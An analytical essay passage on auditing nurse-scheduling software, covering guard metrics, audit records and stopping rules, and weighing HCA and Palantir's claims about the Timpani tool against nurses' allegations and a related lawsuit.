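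Wards in the same hospital also share staff, which can bias the comparison. If the program fills gaps by booking the hospital's temporary nurses early, fewer will be left for the wards still waiting for the program. The program would then look better than it is, partly because it had made the other wards worse. The hospital can check for this by counting missing nurses across all its wards. Introducing the program one hospital at a time can avoid the problem.

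Managers will be tempted to end the comparison early, because they see the time they save in the first month, but a nurse who is thinking of quitting may take a year to leave.

### Measures to keep out of the objective

A penalty for rests under 11 hours could eliminate those short rests even as nurses' average rest fell. For each harm the objective penalises, the hospital therefore also needs to track a related measure that the program isn't optimising.

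| What the objective counts | What to watch as well |
|---|---|
| Rests under 11 hours | Rests between 11 and 12 hours, and sick leave |
| Missing nurses | Late checks of vital signs, and missed breaks |
| Total refused requests | The most refusals for any one nurse, and the number of requests made |
| Cancelled shifts | Nurses sent home partway through a shift |
| Shifts without an experienced nurse | How many junior nurses each experienced nurse has to support |

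If the hospital later adds one of the measures on the right to the objective, it should find another measure to replace it. It should also keep these measures out of managers' bonuses, because a manager can improve some of them by discouraging people from reporting sickness or asking for days off.

### Audit records and appeals

An auditor should be able to run the program again on last March's data and get the same roster. Many hospitals would probably fail this test, because software updates change the formula and staff overwrite old requests. To pass, a hospital has to keep the formula and requests used for each roster, as well as the roster itself.

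| Record | What it lets an auditor find out |
|---|---|
| Staff, requests, forecasts and staffing targets as they stood when the program ran | Whether a bad roster came from bad data |
| The version of the program, its constraints and its weights | Whether someone changed the formula |
| The solver's time limit and random starting number | Whether the search stopped too early |
| The program's first roster | What the software did before anyone edited it |
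| Every later change, with its time, author and reason | Whether people improved the roster or made it worse |
| Calls to off-duty staff, answered or not | How often the hospital can fill a gap |
| Appeals and replies | Whether nurses can get a mistake corrected |
| Clock-in and clock-out times | What people worked |

The hospital should start keeping these records at least a year before it switches systems, as far as the old one allows, and keep them for several years afterwards. Some are sensitive, because a pattern of requests can reveal a pregnancy, a religion or an illness. The hospital can protect nurses' privacy and still preserve the evidence by replacing names with codes and restricting who can see the records.

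Nurses also need a way to challenge a roster before they work it. An appeal should go to someone who can change the shift and who knows the ward or can phone somebody who does. That person should have to answer by a fixed date and give a reason. The hospital can publish how many appeals it receives, how many succeed and how long they take. A fall in appeals is good news only if swaps and refused requests also fall. Otherwise, nurses may have stopped appealing because it never works.

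### Deciding in advance when to stop

A hospital should write down what would make it stop using a program before it pays for the program and trains its managers, because afterwards it will find reasons to keep going. Some events, such as a roster that assigns someone to a role they aren't licensed for, justify stopping the first time they happen. For most harms, the hospital has to distinguish a real increase from a bad month.

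Suppose that each ward normally has eight short-staffed shifts in a four-week period, and these occur independently. With 20 wards and 13 periods a year, a rule that halts the program on any ward with 14 or more short-staffed shifts in a period would cause about nine false alarms a year. Raising the threshold to 16 would cut that to about two. If the program doubled the average to 16, the higher threshold would detect the increase in the first period 53% of the time and within two periods 78% of the time. Real shortages come in clusters, such as during a flu outbreak, so false alarms would be more common than this. Comparing each ward with wards still waiting to get the program helps, because flu affects both.

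The rule should name the person who can stop the program, and that person shouldn't be responsible for the wage bill. It should also cover what happens after a halt. The halt should usually take effect from the next roster, because withdrawing a published one would cause many short-notice changes. Somebody then has to write the next roster by hand, and head nurses who haven't done it for three years may struggle. Having each of them write one roster a year without the program would keep up the skill and provide a new comparison for the program's rosters.

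### When managers change the roster

Most hospitals rely on a manager's review to catch the program's mistakes. The evidence on letting managers override the program is mixed. Gap's managers did so to make schedules steadier, and the Belgian head nurses did so to get rosters they preferred. But the planners who ignored a program's suggestions for trainees left the inequality in place.

Overrides seem to help most when the person making them has information that the program lacks, or a clear plan for what to improve. They do harm when the person is protecting a budget, as the manager at Sears was, or a favourite employee. They also do harm when the program was set up to meet a goal that is hard to judge from a single month, such as sharing weekends fairly, because each swap that upsets the balance looks harmless.

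A hospital can measure part of this from its own log. For each reason managers give for their changes, it can compare the harmful events in the program's roster with those in the edited one. If changes labelled "request from nurse" reduce the number of refused days off and create few short rests between shifts, managers should keep making them. If changes labelled "budget" account for most of the cancelled shifts, new weights in the program won't solve the problem. The hospital can't tell from the log whether a patient would have done better under the original roster. To learn that, a hospital group could randomly assign some hospitals to let managers edit freely and others to require a second signature for non-urgent changes.

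A review also takes time. If 40 nurses on a ward each work 12 shifts in four weeks, the roster has 480 assignments, and a manager who spends an hour reviewing it has seven and a half seconds for each one. That may be enough to spot an empty night shift, but hardly enough to notice that the same nurse has been given a bad set of shifts for the third month running.

### How Timpani works and how it spread

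The dispute over Timpani involves many of these questions. Timpani is a scheduling tool that the American hospital chain HCA Healthcare developed with the data software company Palantir. Each nurse has a profile listing the roles she can fill and the schedule she prefers. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses’ schedules*, an account of the 2023 pilot, the system combines these profiles with forecasts of patient numbers to generate a schedule, which a manager then reviews. HCA Healthcare's *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025) adds that the program runs millions of scenarios and is designed to produce a suitable mix of experience and licences.

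News reports call Timpani an AI system, but HCA Healthcare has also described it as a "rules-based logic algorithm". The part that assigns shifts is therefore probably closely related to the rostering programs that researchers publish, and an auditor could ask the same questions about its constraints and weights.

HCA launched Timpani at nine sites in 2023. By about 2024 it was in 50 hospitals, according to HealthTrust's *Leveraging data & technology for transformative healthcare solutions*. By November 2026 HCA put the number at more than 130, according to *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), El Financiero's Spanish version of a Bloomberg story. HCA has about 190 locations.

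HCA says it asked nurses what they needed before designing anything, and that the nurses wanted a better balance of experience and licences on each shift. Michael Schlosser, who leads the company's technology programme, also described careful testing with nurses involved from the start, according to the summary of his interview in KFF's *AI at Scale* (2026). Testing a program with its users is good practice, but managers use Timpani to write schedules, and the nurses who work those schedules may want something different.

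### What HCA's figures measure

The claim that Timpani saves managers time is the easiest to believe. HCA told a Palantir customer event that writing a schedule took one hour in the 2023 pilot, down from 10 to 20 hours a month. Schlosser's *HCA Healthcare’s strategic approach to scaling artificial intelligence* gives two to three hours per schedule at one site, though more than 1,000 nursing departments use the tool. Even at three hours, the saving is large, and HCA says managers now have more time for staff and patients.

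Some of that scheduling work may have shifted from managers to nurses. Nurses told the magazine Wired that they now spend longer trading shifts and appealing against schedules. If a manager saves 12 hours on a schedule for 40 nurses, 18 extra minutes from each nurse would cancel the saving. HCA could check this by counting swaps and appeals before and after the change.

The company's best-known figure is that Timpani met 98% of nurses' requests for time off. The 2025 article that gives this figure doesn't specify the hospitals, the months, or the share of requests managers used to grant. HCA has since told Wired that Timpani schedules nurses on 1% of the days they ask to have off, a slightly better result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), an unsigned summary of Wired's report.

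An average of 1% sounds negligible, but a nurse makes many requests. Suppose she asks for 100 days off in a year, and the program refuses each one with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. The chance that she has at least one refusal is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63.

So about 63% of nurses would have to work on at least one day they had asked to have off. At a refusal rate of 2%, the share would be 87%. At a rate of 1%, 100 nurses with 100 requests each would get 100 refusals, distributed roughly as follows.

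| Refused days in the year | Nurses, if refusals are random | Nurses, if refusals fall on ten people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 90 |
| One | 37 | 0 |
| Two | 18 | 0 |
| Three or more | 8 | 10, with ten refusals each |

HCA's figure would be 1% in both columns. In practice, a request is more likely to be refused on days when many people want to be off, and those may be the days that matter most to them. Refusals probably fall neither at random nor on a fixed group.

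Lee Barker, a nurse at an HCA psychiatric centre in Missouri and a leader of the union National Nurses United, told Wired that within a year of Timpani's arrival essentially every nurse there had been assigned to work on a requested day off. Barker said this had previously been unheard of at the centre. Barker and HCA may both be right. By the same calculation, if each nurse made 100 requests, a refusal rate of about 3% would be enough for 95% of nurses to have at least one request refused. The centre could have a rate like that while the average for the whole company stayed at 1%.

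Nurses also request particular shifts, not only days off. Amber Retzloff, a critical-care nurse in Florida and another union leader, told Wired that she had requested 50 particular shifts over four months and that the software had given her different ones more than half the time. A measure of refused days off would count one of these changes only if she had also marked the new day as unavailable. Fifty shifts is about a full-time nurse's whole schedule for four months, though, and no program could give everyone exactly the shifts they choose. A fair test would compare how often the software gave her the shifts she requested with how often her manager used to.

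A second 98% figure concerns experience. According to Bot Mutiny, Schlosser has written that over 98% of schedules "include a mix of skill and experiences". Retzloff, who has ten years of bedside experience, described recent shifts on which all four of her colleagues were junior, and said she had to delay care for the sickest patients to guide those colleagues. If a "mix" means at least one experienced nurse and one junior nurse, those shifts would count as successes. The ratio of junior to senior nurses would be more informative. Even if the 98% refers to single shifts, a ward with two shifts a day could have about 15 shifts a year without a mix.

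Schlosser also credits Timpani with better retention and less use of expensive contract nurses. Both are plausible, since a program that fills shifts earlier should reduce the need for agency nurses. But HCA introduced Timpani while American hospitals were recovering from the pandemic, when many had lost staff and hired contract nurses at very high rates. Retention could have risen and the use of contract nurses fallen without new software. As with ASTER in Los Angeles, a comparison with hospitals that kept their old system would help to show how much the software contributed.

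### What nurses allege

*HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool* (Twenter, 2026) describes ignored shift preferences and staffing concerns at more than one location. The six nurses who spoke to Wired alleged that Timpani often schedules too few nurses or too few experienced ones, particularly on Sundays, and some alleged that it may have harmed patients. Barker claims that several colleagues quit over Timpani and that workplace injuries rose during its first year at the centre.

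*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) draws on focus groups with nurses to examine Timpani. It was written for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. The report opens with a composite nurse based on several people's experiences. She spends a week looking for anyone who can override the scheduling system, then comes in for a shift she had asked not to work. Some participating nurses said that Timpani had made them work six shifts in a row, according to El Financiero. A Chinese news brief on the report, 格隆汇's *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026), also mentions ignored leave requests and one intensive-care schedule that was badly short of staff.

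A missing constraint could produce six shifts in a row. Full-time nurses in American hospitals typically work three 12-hour shifts a week. A program that limits the shifts in each week, but doesn't limit runs that cross from one week into the next, could schedule a nurse from Thursday to Saturday and again from Sunday to Tuesday. Whether this happened at HCA is unknown. Some nurses ask for long runs to get a long break afterwards, and the request log would show whether the nurses at HCA did.

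The sharpest disagreement is over who makes the decisions. HCA says that nursing leaders make the final scheduling decisions, and its 2025 article quotes a director at a Tennessee hospital who promised her team that she would review the schedules. Nurses told Wired that some local managers could edit Timpani's schedules at first but now have to send problems to a central team in Nashville, which rules on appeals without speaking to the people involved. Barker and Retzloff said that when an appeal fails, attempts to swap the shift succeed only about half the time. In August 2026, National Nurses United accused HCA of using Timpani to take local managers out of staffing decisions. These accounts are partly compatible, because the people in Nashville could also be nursing leaders, but even then they might be unable to see that a ward's only experienced nurse is worn out.

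If HCA did move schedule editing from wards to Nashville, it may have done so because local managers were undoing fair schedules to please particular nurses. If the dates of the change at each hospital were known, researchers could compare short rests, refusals and missing nurses before and after it. This would be useful evidence on overrides in general.

The union has taken the dispute outside the hospitals. National Nurses United's *Union nurses to protest Palantir and HCA collaboration at Frist Gala* announced a demonstration in Nashville in April 2026. KWBU's *Nurses in Austin join nationwide protest against AI firm Palantir's role* (2026) reports that nurses there joined a nationwide protest in August. The union then called another protest in Tampa for 2 December to demand that HCA end its contracts with Palantir. The nurses claim that the aim is to cut staffing, according to WGCU's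 *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026). The union has also filed a grievance at Barker's centre, where it has about 500 nurses, arguing that HCA doesn't do enough to honour scheduling preferences. By October the grievance was probably heading for arbitration.

These protests are weak evidence about the software. National Nurses United also objects to Palantir's contracts with the Defense Department and the immigration authorities, so some nurses might oppose Timpani however good its schedules were. The union represents about 10,000 of HCA's 100,000 nurses, and reporters and focus groups are more likely to hear from people with complaints. The selection of managers and nurses in HCA's own magazine is just as skewed in the software's favor.

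HCA's spokesperson, Harlow Sumerford, said that describing Timpani as "designed to reduce staffing at the expense of patient care" misrepresents it. He told Wired that the company aims to have nurses with the right skills and experience available while considering their preferences, and that it keeps improving the tool with their feedback. In its general sales pitch to hospitals, Palantir says its software has helped them see more patients at lower cost with the same or better quality. That is compatible with good staffing, but it doesn't show whether cost or staffing takes priority when they conflict.

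Understaffed shifts could also have a cause other than the scheduler. According to the union, nurses had protested staffing cuts at HCA for years before the April demonstration. If HCA sets a ward's staffing target too low, the remedy is to raise it, and replacing Timpani would change little.

On the public evidence, Timpani very probably saves managers time and grants most requests for days off. The nurses' accounts are specific enough, and come from enough hospitals, to make it likely that some wards have had worse schedules since HCA began using it. Nobody has shown publicly that it has worsened nurse shortages on HCA's wards or harmed patients.

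### The data that would settle the dispute

In July 2026 Angelique Russell, who had managed data scientists at HCA, sued the company, alleging that it fired her in retaliation for raising concerns about Timpani. She also accuses HCA of routinely deleting data that the tool uses to build schedules, which she says prevented anyone from auditing how well it worked. HCA had not formally responded in court when Wired published its report in the autumn. Proof of deletion would mean that some of HCA's claims couldn't be checked, but it wouldn't establish that HCA was hiding anything, because companies also delete data for ordinary reasons such as privacy and storage costs.

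| Question | Records that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Does Timpani refuse more days off than managers did? | Requests and refusals for each nurse, by day of the week, before and after |
| Are shifts thinner? | Nurses needed, scheduled and present on every shift, with any changes to the targets |
| Are shifts less experienced? | Each nurse's years of experience, matched to the shifts she worked |
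| Who decides? | Every edit and appeal, with the person's job, the reason and the time taken |
| Did Timpani improve retention? | Monthly resignations at hospitals with and without it, from before 2023 |
| Did HCA delete data? | Its retention rules, deletion logs and backups |

HCA is unusually well placed to answer the first five questions because it introduced Timpani in waves, and about 60 of its locations still don't use it. It has tens of thousands of nurses, so it could detect even a modest change in resignations by comparing hospitals that adopted Timpani early, those that adopted it late and those that don't have it yet. As far as anyone outside the company knows, the order wasn't random, so the analysis would have to check that the groups had similar trends before Timpani was introduced. An independent university team could do this within months if HCA gave it the records.

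Several people could demand those records if HCA doesn't volunteer them. American labour law generally requires an employer to give a union the information it needs to pursue a grievance. National Nurses United says HCA has rejected its requests for information about the technology, and the union could challenge those refusals before the National Labor Relations Board. An arbitrator in the Missouri case could ask for the centre's requests and refusals. Barker's claim about injuries is easier to check, because employees and their representatives have a right to see the workplace injury log. Russell's lawyers can seek the deletion logs if the case goes ahead, and hospital inspectors can ask for staffing records. HCA's board could order the whole comparison at any time. Laws on automated decisions are less useful, since even California's new one covers only discipline and dismissal.

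Federal rules require employers to keep payroll records for three years and time cards for two, so HCA may already have discarded the time cards from before the first hospitals switched to Timpani in 2023. Payroll records and time cards from hospitals that switched later could still show long runs of shifts and short rests, but they can't show which days nurses asked to have off or what Timpani's schedule looked like before a manager changed it.
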